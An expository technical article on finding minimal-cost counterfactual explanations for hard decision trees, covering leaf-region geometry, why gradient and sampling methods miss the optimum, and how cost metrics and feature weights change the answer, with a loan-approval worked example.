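# Exact counterfactual search for decision trees: finding the smallest feature change that flips the prediction

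## Decision trees, leaf regions and counterfactuals

A decision tree is a classifier in the form of a flow chart. Its input is a list of features, such as the income, debt and age of a loan applicant. The input starts at the top node, the root. Each internal node applies a yes/no test that sends the input down one of two branches, until the input reaches a leaf. The leaf's class label is the prediction. Trees are common in business, medicine and law, largely because a person can follow the path and see which tests led to the prediction.

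A counterfactual is a changed input that the tree assigns to some other class of interest. The original input is the *source*, and the class that the changed input must receive is the *target class*. One source usually has endless counterfactuals: an applicant whom a bank has refused could in principle triple their income and pay off every debt. Exact counterfactual search means finding the *optimal* one, which has the lowest cost, along with a proof that nothing cheaper exists. (Some authors reserve the word "counterfactual" for the optimal one.)

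### Hard trees and their tests

A hard tree sends each input to exactly one leaf, whereas a soft tree sends it down every path and weights each path's contribution to the prediction by a probability. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) covers only hard trees, and the geometry of leaf regions depends on that restriction.

An axis-aligned tree compares one feature with a threshold at each node, for example income with $50,000. An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, write the oblique test on d features as

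a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d + a_{d+1} > 0.

An oblique test is axis-aligned when only one of its feature coefficients is nonzero. On a plot of two features, an axis-aligned test splits the data along a vertical or horizontal line, while an oblique test can split it along a line at any angle.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose income exceeds their debt by some fixed amount. A single oblique test can express that rule. An axis-aligned tree has to approximate the slanting boundary with a staircase, and a closer fit needs more steps and therefore more leaves. But Murthy and colleagues point out that an oblique tree with fewer leaves can still hold more information, because every test has a coefficient for each feature. Breiman and colleagues proposed the first method for building oblique trees in 1984, but these trees are hard to train well, and axis-aligned trees remained more common.

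### A loan tree with four leaves

For example, a bank might decide loans with a small axis-aligned tree that has two features, income x₁ and debt x₂, both in units of $10,000. The root tests whether x₁ ≥ 5. If x₁ ≥ 5, the bank approves the loan when x₂ < 3 and refuses it otherwise. If x₁ < 5, the bank approves the loan when x₂ < 2.5 and refuses it otherwise.

An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $40,000 is at the point (4, 4). The root test fails because 4 is less than 5, and the debt test on that branch fails because 4 is not below 2.5. The applicant therefore reaches a leaf labeled "refuse".

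With income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, the root test is a vertical line at income 5. A horizontal line at debt 3 divides the region to its right, and another at debt 2.5 divides the region to its left. These lines form four rectangles, one per leaf.

| Rectangle | Income x₁ | Debt x₂ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower right | 5 or more | below 3 | approve |
| Upper right | 5 or more | 3 or more | refuse |
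| Lower left | below 5 | below 2.5 | approve |
| Upper left | below 5 | 2.5 or more | refuse |

The approved applicants occupy a strip along the bottom of the plot, and the strip's top edge rises by half a unit at income 5. The applicant at (4, 4) is in the upper left rectangle.

### Why every leaf owns a box or a polytope

The same construction works for any axis-aligned tree, with any number of features. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compute the boxes. The method starts at the root with a box in which every feature's interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Each test can change only the interval of the feature it tests. If a node tests whether feature t is at most η, the "yes" branch lowers the upper end of that feature's interval to η unless it is already lower, and the "no" branch raises the lower end to η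 unless it is already higher. The box at a leaf is the leaf region, the set of all inputs that reach that leaf. For the lower left leaf of the loan tree, the failed root test caps income at 5 and the debt test caps debt at 2.5. A feature that is not tested on the path keeps its whole range, so inputs that reach the leaf can take any value for it. One pass through a tree with n nodes and d features produces every box in time proportional to n times d.

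With oblique tests there are no separate intervals to update, so one collects inequalities instead. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada write the test at node j as w_j·x + b_j ≥ 0, where w_j is the list of weights and b_j a constant; an input that satisfies it goes right, and any other goes left. Let z_j be +1 if the path to a leaf turns right at node j and −1 if it turns left. The region of the leaf then consists of all x for which

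z_j (w_j·x + b_j) ≥ 0 at every internal node j on the path.

Each inequality keeps the half of the space on one side of a flat boundary. The overlap of several such halves is a polytope, a convex region with flat sides that may extend to infinity in some directions. A box is the special case in which every side is at right angles to an axis. The tree sends points exactly on a boundary to the right, but the "≥" also includes them in the left-hand region. In the loan tree, someone with an income of 6 and a debt of exactly 3 is on the edge of the approved box, but the bank refuses them. An answer on an edge may therefore need a small extra change, called a margin, to flip the prediction.

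Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) state in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* that a tree with L leaves and depth D divides the input space into L convex polyhedra, each described by at most D linear constraints. The prediction is constant within each polyhedron, so it can change only at the boundaries between these finitely many regions.

Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, but the set of all inputs with a given label generally isn't. For example, the bank approves applicants at (3, 2.4) and (5, 2.9) but refuses one halfway between them, at (4, 2.65). Much of the difficulty of the search comes from this lack of convexity, and dividing the inputs into regions avoids this problem.

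### The problem to solve

Write T(x) for the class that the tree assigns to x, and E(x; source) for the cost of changing the source into x. The cost is zero at the source itself and normally positive everywhere else. In the formulation of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, the task is to

minimise E(x; source) over all x,
subject to T(x) = target class, c(x) = 0 and d(x) ≥ 0.

The functions c and d express any other constraints. An equality in c can fix a feature that nobody can change, such as country of birth, and an inequality in d can require that age never decreases. For the refused applicant, the problem is to minimize the cost function over moves from (4, 4) into either of the two approved rectangles. Which rectangle contains the solution depends on the cost function.

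The condition on T(x) is difficult to handle because T jumps between values at region boundaries. For a hard tree, the search can be split into a finite list of easier problems, one for each leaf with the target label. Few other classifiers allow a similar approach. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, surveyed the known complexity results and found the search computationally hard for combinations of models and for most single models, with decision trees among the few exceptions.

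A common variant requires only that T(x) differ from the source's class. With two classes, as in the loan tree, the two versions are equivalent. With more than two, their answers can differ, and someone who wants a particular outcome will rarely be satisfied with just any change of class.

### Explanation and attack

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people subject to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. Such a statement can help the applicant understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, or see what to change before applying again. The literature also uses the term "recourse" when the aim is to turn an unfavourable outcome into a favourable one. The statement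 describes the model's behaviour, not cause and effect in the world, so it doesn't tell the applicant how to earn another £15,000 or what else in their life would change if they did.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to cause a classifier to make a mistake. The change should be small so that it escapes notice or takes the attacker little effort, as when a spammer edits a message just enough to pass a filter. Wachter and colleagues called one standard definition of such a change "a counterfactual by a different name", and Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), treat adversarial examples and counterfactuals as formally equivalent. They say the difference is in what the features mean to people, who can talk about an income but not about a single pixel.

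Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ because an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A classifier that is always right still has counterfactuals, because some inputs belong to other classes and one of them is nearest, but it has no adversarial examples. In Freiesleben's loan example, a counterfactual might be that the applicant would have been approved with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. An attack might consist of declaring two more pets than the applicant owns, if the model responds to the number of pets and the bank never checks it.

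The distinction between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations seems right conceptually, but it doesn't affect the search. The true class of x does not appear in the optimisation problem, so the same algorithm can find both, and results from either literature apply to the other. The choice of cost and constraints does vary. Verma and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), note that attacks, often on images, aim for imperceptible changes, whereas a useful explanation changes few features, and only ones that a person can act on.

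An exact minimum matters quite a lot to the person affected, because people read a counterfactual as the least they would have to do, and an approximate method can overstate it badly. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) reports that heuristics for models made of many trees regularly overshoot, in some cases by factors of more than ten. It also warns that the errors can be uneven, so that one applicant receives nearly minimal advice while another is told to change far more than the model requires. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) points out that some heuristics return nothing even though a counterfactual exists. An answer that is close to the minimum can also mislead. In an example of Freiesleben's, an alternative input differs from the closest counterfactual only in that it also changes the applicant's gender. The model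 ignores gender at that point, but the applicant would reasonably conclude that it had played a part.

Wachter and colleagues caution that the closest counterfactual isn't always the most helpful, and that several different ones may serve a person better. This is a fair reason not to stop at one answer, but a weaker reason not to compute the minimum, since without it nobody knows how much extra effort the alternatives would take.

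A defender needs the exact size of the smallest change that fools the model, or a proven lower bound on it, to guarantee that no adversarial example lies within a given distance, as Chen and colleagues explain. A successful attack shows only that this minimum is no larger than the change it used. An attacker doesn't need the exact minimum, because a slightly larger change still fools the model. Freiesleben notes that examples further from the boundary often work better against other models.

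### From customer retention to exact search

Searching a tree's leaves for a better outcome began in marketing, before this field used the word "counterfactual". In *Postprocessing Decision Trees to Extract Actionable Knowledge*, Yang, Yin and colleagues studied what a company should do to keep customers who were likely to leave. Their "leaf-node search" compares a customer's current leaf with every other leaf. In the worked example, a bank's customer called Jack is in a leaf with a 20% chance of staying loyal, and a fully loyal Jack would be worth $1,000. The bank's best option is to raise Jack's service level, which costs $200 and moves him to a leaf with an 80% chance. The gain of 60 percentage points is worth $600, so the net profit is $400. Moving him to a leaf at 50% would cost $250 and net only $50. Another leaf offers 90%, but Jack would have to be a woman to reach it, so its cost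 is infinite. The last leaf is worse than Jack's own.

This is already an exhaustive search over leaves with a cost for each change, though it maximises profit, whereas counterfactual search minimises the size of the change. The journal article that followed, *Extracting Actionable Knowledge from Decision Trees* (2007), addresses moving whole groups of customers, with categorical features only. That problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so the article uses a greedy approximation. Finding the best leaf for Jack alone is easy, but the group problem is hard because many customers must share a limited set of actions.

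Research then moved to forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2015) looks for the smallest change that moves an input into a desired class. It shows that the problem is NP-hard for forests and expresses it as an integer linear program. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) solves essentially the same problem for an attacker trying to evade a classifier, and uses the exact minima to compare the robustness of different models.

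Wachter and colleagues gave the task its current name and its best-known example in 2017. Their method relied on differentiable models, so it does not apply to trees with hard splits. By 2019, robustness researchers had exact methods for a single tree. Chen and colleagues found the smallest change for an axis-aligned tree in time proportional to the tree's size, measuring a change by the largest change to any one feature. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues solved one convex problem for each leaf region.

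Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) cite neither of these and say that, to their knowledge, earlier counterfactual work on trees was limited to axis-aligned trees and two classes. Searching region by region was not entirely new, but they added a treatment designed for the person who wants a different decision. That person can choose a target class from any number of classes and freely choose the costs and constraints. The treatment covers both axis-aligned and oblique trees, with categorical and continuous features.

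## Why gradient-based search fails on a hard tree

Many methods for finding counterfactuals use gradient descent. The gradient of a function lists how fast the function changes as each feature increases, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that decreases the function fastest. This procedure suits neural networks because a small change to the input usually changes the output a little, but it doesn't suit hard trees because their output is constant within each leaf region.

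### The standard objective

Gradient descent cannot deal directly with the condition that the model must assign x to the target class. Wachter and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty. In the notation of Artelt and colleagues, with h(x) for the model's output, the method minimises

ℓ(h(x), target class) + λ E(x; source).

The first term is the prediction loss, which is large when the output is far from the target. The positive number λ sets the weight of the cost. If a neural network outputs a probability of approval, the gradient of the loss pushes the applicant toward approval while the gradient of the cost pulls them back toward the source. With a good λ, the two balance close to the boundary. If λ is too large, the search stops before the decision changes, and if it is too small, the answer is further from the source than necessary.

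### Zero gradients and jumps

Take the refused applicant at (4, 4) in the loan tree, keep their income at 4, and let only their debt x₂ vary. Let the prediction loss be 1 when the bank refuses and 0 when it approves, let the cost be the squared change in debt, and set λ to 0.1. The objective is then

1 + 0.1(x₂ − 4)² if x₂ ≥ 2.5, and
0.1(x₂ − 4)² if x₂ < 2.5.

The objective is 1 at the source and about 0.225 just below a debt of 2.5, the lowest value this applicant can reach without a higher income. But the slope at the source is exactly zero, so gradient descent never moves from there.

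Starting from a different point doesn't help. At a debt of 3, the slope is −0.2, all of it from the cost term, so a downhill step raises the debt back toward 4. At a debt of 2, where the bank approves the loan, the slope is −0.4, so a downhill step also raises the debt. Small steps eventually take the debt across the threshold, where the objective jumps from 0.225 to 1.225. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump beforehand because it depends only on the objective very close to the current point. Every run ends at the source, where the bank still refuses the loan.

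The gradient is still zero if the loss uses class proportions instead of the label. Many trees store these proportions at each leaf, such as 80% refused and 20% approved, and they are constant within the leaf's region. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gradient of an axis-aligned tree at a random point is zero with probability 1. This gradient shows only that no threshold passes through the point. Oblique trees have the same problem, and so do forests, as *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) points out.

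### Finite differences

The finite-difference method estimates a gradient by changing one feature by a small amount δ, querying the model again, and dividing the change in the loss by δ. On a hard tree, the estimate is zero unless the step crosses a threshold that changes the tree's output. If the applicant at (4, 4) reduces their debt by 0.1, the bank still refuses and the estimate is 0. A reduction of 1.6 crosses the threshold and gives 1/1.6, or about 0.63, while a reduction of 3 gives 0.33. The nonzero estimates depend on the choice of δ, not on any slope of the tree.

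Testing one feature at a time can also miss a change that needs two. The bank approves an applicant with income 5 and debt 2.9. But if the source applicant only raises their income to 5, or only lowers their debt to 2.9, the bank still refuses, so both estimates are zero.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) measured how much this matters for models made of many trees. They attacked a random forest, which averages its trees, and an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of trees trained in sequence. One task was to recognise phishing websites from 48 features. The attacks could shift every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, and the score is the model's accuracy averaged over shifts of different sizes up to that limit. If an attack has no effect, the score equals the model's ordinary accuracy.

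| Attack | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Finite differences (ZOO) | 0.980 | 0.915 |
| Boundary search (HopSkipJump) | 0.653 | 0.805 |
| Random search (Square Attack) | 0.362 | 0.793 |

The finite-difference attack barely affected XGBoost, though random search fooled the model easily. The finite-difference attack had 980 queries per input at each size of shift, while random search had only 150. Its results didn't improve when Rajhans and Khawarev increased the share of features it tested per step from 12% to 100%, or the number of steps from 20 to 200. It had some success on a dataset of network traffic, where it lowered the score from 0.974 to 0.886, but random search lowered the score to 0.299. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the gaps here are very large.

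Rajhans and Khawarev argue that the random forest was more sensitive because averaging makes its boundaries smoother. Its trees were also deeper, with up to 12 levels compared with the other model's 6, so there may just have been more thresholds to cross. A single tree has far fewer thresholds than either model, so finite differences should do even worse on it.

### Replacing the tests with sigmoids

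The usual repair is to turn the hard tree into a soft one. The test x₁ ≥ 5 gives either 0 or 1. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, replaces the jump with a gradual rise:

s(x₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x₁ − 5))).

The value s is the share of the input that goes down the "5 or more" branch. It equals one half at the threshold, and the steepness k controls how quickly s rises.

*FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019) applies this idea to trained trees and forests. It keeps each tree's structure, thresholds and leaves but replaces every test with a sigmoid. A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and the smooth tree outputs the weighted average of the class proportions at all the leaves. For a forest, FOCUS adds up the outputs of the smooth trees and replaces the choice of the top class with a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into probabilities. The smooth model approaches the real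 one as the sigmoids and the softmax become steeper.

The prediction loss in FOCUS is the smooth model's probability for the original class, and it applies only while the real model still predicts that class. Once the real prediction flips, only the distance term remains, and it pulls the point back toward the original input. Lucic and Haned observed both phases in their runs, with the average distance growing until every input had a counterfactual and then shrinking.

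The difficulty is choosing the steepness. The slope of the sigmoid is k·s·(1 − s), and for an applicant with an income of 4 the root test of the loan tree gives these values:

| Steepness k | Share sent to "5 or more" | Slope | Income range over which the share rises from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | $44,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | $4,400 |
| 50 | about 2 × 10⁻²² | about 10⁻²⁰ | $880 |

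With k = 1, the search has a slope to follow, but the smooth tree puts 27% of the weight for someone who earns $40,000 on the branch for people who earn at least $50,000. With k = 10, the smooth test resembles the real one, but the slope is over 400 times smaller, and even a cost term with a small weight can outweigh it. With k = 50, the slope is effectively zero. Multiplying the shares along a path shrinks the slope further. At (4, 4) with k = 10, the total approval weight changes by only about 0.000003 per $10,000 of debt.

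For a threshold one unit away, the sigmoid's slope is largest when its steepness k is about 1.5. But that value is too small to represent a leaf only 0.1 wide, and it leaves almost no slope at a threshold ten units away. Starting with gentle sigmoids and steepening them during the search helps, but the early steps still follow a distorted tree and may lead toward the wrong leaf.

Smoothing can cause errors in both directions. With k = 1 for every test, the smooth loan tree gives the point (4, 2.6) an approval weight of 0.51, but the real bank refuses because 2.6 is not below 2.5. At (5.1, 2.9) the smooth weight is only 0.47, but the real bank approves. A method that relied on the smooth model would return the first point as a counterfactual and reject the second, which is the only real counterfactual of the two. FOCUS avoids the first error by checking the real model.

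Gradient descent cannot avoid local minima, points that are better than everything nearby but not the best overall. From (4, 4) with k = 1, lowering debt raises the approval weight about ten times as fast as raising income does. If the distance term has a small enough weight, descent moves almost straight down and settles near (4, 2.5), a straight-line distance of about 1.5. The nearest approved inputs are beside the corner at income 5 and debt 3, about 1.41 away. To reach them without leaving the approved strip, the search would first have to move further from the source, which the distance term penalizes. Neural networks have this problem too. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada warn that descent on a highly nonlinear model can stop at local minima, some of which don't produce the desired prediction.

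### How well FOCUS performs

Lucic and Haned tested FOCUS on four two-class datasets covering wine quality, loan default, criminal reoffending and online shopping. They removed categorical features and scaled the others from 0 to 1. For each dataset they trained a single tree, a random forest and an AdaBoost model, another kind of forest. Using three distance measures gave 36 settings, and a comparison with the DACE method added six more.

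FOCUS found a counterfactual for every input in all 42 settings, but Lucic and Haned had tuned the steepness and other parameters on the same inputs, and one of their criteria was that every input should receive a counterfactual. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada later reported that FOCUS was slow on large forests and often failed to find any valid answer as the number of features or trees grew.

In all 36 settings, FOCUS found counterfactuals closer to the original input than the best of 1,000 random perturbations. The stronger baseline was Feature Tweaking, a method by Tolomei and colleagues that picks leaves with a different class and moves the features on their paths just past the thresholds. FOCUS had a significantly lower average distance in 20 settings and a higher one in 8, with no clear difference in the other 8. But on single trees Feature Tweaking usually did better. With straight-line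 distance, its average was 0.120 on the loan data, against 0.133 for FOCUS, and 0.119 on the shopping data, against 0.142. So FOCUS missed the minimum on many inputs, by 19% or more on average on the shopping data. Feature Tweaking can also miss the optimum, even on a single tree, as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found in their 2021 experiments.

The comparison with DACE is weaker evidence about minimality. DACE uses integer programming, and with the free version of its solver it could handle only 6 of the 12 models. FOCUS found significantly closer counterfactuals in five of those six settings, but DACE also penalises counterfactuals that look like outliers, so it can choose a more distant point that is more typical.

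Lucic and Haned also measured how often the smooth model's predictions matched the real one's. They matched 70% to 95% of the time across all settings, and 81% to 93% of the time for single trees. Steeper sigmoids would have brought the match closer to 100%, but gentler ones scored better in the tuning, which rewarded valid and close answers. The dilemma in the loan example evidently also occurs in real models.

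There seems to be little reason to use FOCUS on a single tree. It requires every threshold and leaf, just as an exact search does, but returns an answer without a guarantee. The case for it is stronger with large forests, where exact search can take too long.

Newer methods may ignore the tree's structure. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) trains a differentiable surrogate, which stands in for the real models, and a generator that moves inputs toward the target class. It then queries the real models at the generated points and retrains the surrogate on their predictions. This corrects the surrogate where its errors matter most, but it can't reveal a closer counterfactual in an area where the generator produces no points.

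### Searching without gradients

The alternative is to query the model at many points and keep the best one. The simplest version adds random noise to the source, discards every point outside the target class, and returns the closest of the rest. This works poorly near the minimum because so few points there are in the target class. Only about one in a thousand points drawn uniformly within a distance of 1.5 from the applicant at (4, 4) falls in an approved rectangle. Extra features usually make such points even rarer.

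Growing Spheres, a method by Laugel and colleagues, samples points in shells of increasing radius around the source until it finds one with a different class, then undoes as many feature changes as it can. Square Attack changes random blocks of features and keeps each change that increases the model's loss.

Evolutionary methods maintain a population of candidates. In each round they score the candidates by predicted class and the size of the feature change, keep the better ones, combine features from pairs of them, and add random mutations. According to Artelt and colleagues, such methods are a common choice for tree-based models and the most popular one for categorical features. Their examples include DiCE, a widely used tool that can return several counterfactuals at once. Attackers also use this approach. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes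 GenAttack, which evolves adversarial inputs with a genetic algorithm.

A program can also search stored data, such as the tree's training examples. It classifies each record with the tree and returns the nearest one in the target class, as Google's What-If Tool does. The result is believable because it is a real case, but it may be far from the input, and the user's constraints may leave few records to choose from. Suppose the nearest approved record for our applicant is (3, 1), at a distance of 3.16. A boundary search can then repeatedly halve the line between the two points to reach (3.5, 2.5), at half the distance. HopSkipJump starts with a similar step, then samples around the boundary point to choose its next direction. It needs only the model's decisions, not its scores. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) adapts attacks of this kind to tables that mix numerical and categorical features.

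*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares several of these tools on XGBoost models for 21 datasets. Out of 3,755 predictions, DiCE found a valid counterfactual for all but one and changed 2.3 features on average. Growing Spheres succeeded every time and changed 3.5. The method of Wachter and colleagues succeeded 3,461 times, but it changed 20.6 features and took 41 seconds on average. The output of a boosted ensemble changes in many small steps, which gives an optimiser more guidance than a single tree does and helps explain these successes. Counting changed features also puts the Wachter method at a disadvantage, because it minimises total change. Still, the formal method proposed in the paper changed only 1.97 features on average, so even DiCE often changed more features than necessary.

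### Why sampling cannot prove a minimum

A query reveals the class of only one point. Suppose a million queries to the loan model near the source find no approval closer than 1.41. The tree could still contain two more income tests, at 4.300 and 4.301, that create a $10-wide strip in which the bank approves everyone. The applicant at (4, 4) would then need only $3,000 more in income to be approved. If none of the million points fell inside the strip, the queries would return the same results whether or not it existed. More queries make missing such a strip less likely, but no finite number rules it out.

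Günther and colleagues distinguish *weak* counterfactuals, which can be at any distance, from *strong* ones, which are optimal. A strong counterfactual guarantees that every point closer to the source has the source's class. They prove that for trees of unlimited depth, a weak one gives no reliable information about the labels of other points. They also claim that all practical implementations return weak counterfactuals because they rely on heuristics. This is too broad, since exact methods exist for single trees. Those methods can give the guarantee because they work with whole leaf regions, so they find a strip $10 wide as easily as any other leaf.

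To do so they need the tree's thresholds, but an applicant, an outside auditor or an attacker may only be able to submit inputs and see the decisions. For them, gradient-free search may be the only option, and it also works unchanged if the bank replaces its tree with another model. Its answers also help someone who has the tree, because an exact search can then skip every leaf region that requires a larger change than the best counterfactual found so far.

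## Setting the cost of a change and the changes allowed

The "smallest" change is undefined until someone chooses how to measure cost. Counterfactual methods define "closest" in different ways, as Amgoud and Cooper (2026) note in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. In the loan tree, the choice of cost alone determines whether the smallest change for the applicant at (4, 4) is only to pay off debt or also to earn more.

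### Common costs

Let δ = x − source, so δᵢ is the change in feature i. The table lists four common costs for the nearest point of each approved rectangle. Moving to (4, 2.5) changes only debt, while moving to (5, 3) changes both features. Both points are on an edge, so a real answer also needs a small margin.

| Cost | Formula | Debt to 2.5 | Income to 5, debt to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of nonzero δᵢ | **1** | 2 |
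| ℓ1 | sum of \|δᵢ\| | **1.5** | 2 |
| Squared ℓ2 | sum of δᵢ² | 2.25 | **2** |
| ℓ∞ | largest \|δᵢ\| | 1.5 | **1** |

Under ℓ0 or ℓ1, the smallest change is for the applicant to pay off $15,000. Under squared ℓ2 or ℓ∞, it is to pay off $10,000 and earn $10,000 more. Within a single leaf region of an axis-aligned tree, ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 give the same solution, but the loan tree shows that they can rank the leaves differently. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's statement that the two costs give the same solution on an axis-aligned tree therefore does not always hold across leaves.

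ℓ0, also known as the Hamming distance, gives the fewest changes that flip the output, as *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) explains, but it ignores their size. ℓ1 also tends to change few features, and it keeps the total change small. Squared ℓ2 makes one large change more expensive than several small ones with the same total, so it tends to spread the change over many features. ℓ∞ counts only the largest change, so every other feature can move by up to that amount for free.

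A slanted boundary makes these differences clearer. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. This rule is an oblique tree with a single test. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. Under ℓ1, the smallest change adds $5,000 to the balance and leaves the salary unchanged, because each dollar of balance counts five times. Under squared ℓ2, the changes are proportional to the test's weights, with about $960 more salary and $4,810 more balance. Under ℓ∞, both rise by about $4,170.

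The cost also determines the type of optimisation problem to solve in each leaf region. With linear constraints, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ give linear programs, and squared ℓ2 gives a convex quadratic program. The ℓ1 program replaces each |δᵢ| with a variable tᵢ, requires −tᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ tᵢ, and minimises the sum of the tᵢ. At the minimum, each tᵢ equals |δᵢ|. The ℓ∞ program uses a single t to bound every feature's change. ℓ0 isn't convex, since the midpoint between a change to income alone and a change to debt alone involves both features. Minimising ℓ0 on an oblique tree generally requires a mixed-integer program.

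Multiplying each feature's term by a positive weight doesn't change any of this, but it can change the answer. Under ℓ1, the loan applicant should change both features once a unit of debt is weighted more than twice as heavily as a unit of income. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) also allows different weights for increases and decreases, because raising income is usually harder than lowering it.

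The general quadratic cost can also take account of pairs of features:

δᵀQδ = sum over all i and j of qᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ.

The diagonal entries of the symmetric matrix Q set the cost of changing each feature alone. A negative qᵢⱼ lowers the cost of moving features i and j in the same direction and raises the cost of moving them in opposite directions. If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that no change has a negative cost, the cost is convex. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada use such a matrix to make neighbouring pixels of an image change together. *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models* (2019) had already defined this cost as the "generalized L2 distance", although Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada believed they were the first to use it for counterfactuals. Cui and colleagues had used a special case, the Mahalanobis distance, in 2015.

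Pair terms can have side effects. Suppose an adviser thinks that earning more while paying off debt is harder than the two separate costs suggest, and sets the diagonal entries to 1 and the others to −0.25. The change to (5, 3) now costs 2.5, more than the 2.25 for paying off debt alone. But the −0.25 entries also reduce the cost of lowering both features together. The minimum is therefore at an income of 3.625 and a debt of 2.5, with a cost of about 2.11, which means a pay cut of $3,750. If income is not allowed to fall, the answer is again (4, 2.5).

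### How units change the answer

The Adult dataset is a standard benchmark for predicting whether a person makes at least $50,000 a year. Its features include weekly working hours, from 1 to 99, and capital gain, from $0 to $99,999. If changes are measured in raw units, a $1 change in capital gain counts as much as a one-hour change in weekly working hours.

Categorical features also have a scale problem. One-hot encoding gives each category a 0/1 variable, and exactly one of these variables equals 1. Switching categories changes one variable from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the cost is 1 + 1 = 2 under both ℓ1 and squared ℓ2. If capital gain is left in dollars, a change of race therefore has the same ℓ1 cost as a $2 change in capital gain.

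Wachter and colleagues showed how much scale matters with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would give each student an average predicted grade. One student with an above-average prediction had a GPA of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With race restricted to its two valid values, the answers for this student were:

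| Cost | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2, raw units | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared ℓ2, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| ℓ1, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

GPAs cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so in raw units even an impossible GPA of −1.6 counts as a modest change.

### Choosing the weights

The simplest remedy is to divide each change by the feature's range, as Karimi and colleagues do. In the Adult data, a change of one hour of work per week then counts as much as a change of about $1,020 in capital gain. This method needs only each feature's minimum and maximum, and no change within the range has a cost above 1. However, a single extreme value can stretch a feature's range, which lowers the cost of changing that feature for everyone.

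Wachter and colleagues instead divide by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of a feature's values from their own median. Outliers have little effect on it, and changes to features that vary a lot between people get a lower cost. But if more than half of the records share a value, for example if most people have no capital gain, the MAD is zero and the cost is undefined. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) points out that the MAD is therefore useless for 0/1 variables and substitutes a rescaled standard deviation. The standard deviation of a 0/1 variable is small when one value is rare, so a switch to a rare category gets a high cost. Russell gives the rescaling factor as 1.48, but that factor applies to the weight, which is one divided by the spread. To match the MAD of normally distributed data, the standard deviation itself must be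 multiplied by the reciprocal, about 0.67. Any measure of spread also requires the training data, which someone who has only the tree may lack.

Switching category changes two one-hot entries, so one can halve the one-hot cost to count the switch once. If changes are also divided by the feature's range, a switch costs 1, the same as a change of 98 hours of work or $99,999 of capital gain. Without the halving, a switch would cost more than any possible change to a single numeric feature. Parmentier and Vidal instead give each category its own cost, so a vocational degree can have a lower cost than a doctorate.

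Dividing by range or spread is a sensible default because it makes the result independent of units. But how much a feature varies between people is a poor guide to how hard it is for one person to change. Ages vary widely, for example, but nobody can get younger. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada recommend that users choose the weights according to both the range of each feature and its perceived cost.

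Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose asking people before the search starts. Users can rank the features by difficulty or score them, and a formula turns a score s into a weight:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · ((s − 1)/(s_max − 1))^α.

s_max is the highest score that the person gives to any feature they can change. If the weights run from 1 to 7, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7 when α = 1. With α = 2 they become 1, 1.67, 3.67 and 7, so the hardest feature stands out more. Of these remedies, only this one reflects a person's own circumstances. But Budde and colleagues acknowledge that scores cannot fully capture someone's true costs, and they tested the method on simulated preferences. The answers still sometimes included a person's least preferred feature, because a high weight discourages a change without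 forbidding it.

### Constraints, in the order to set them

Constraints rule changes out altogether. It makes sense to start with those that apply to everyone.

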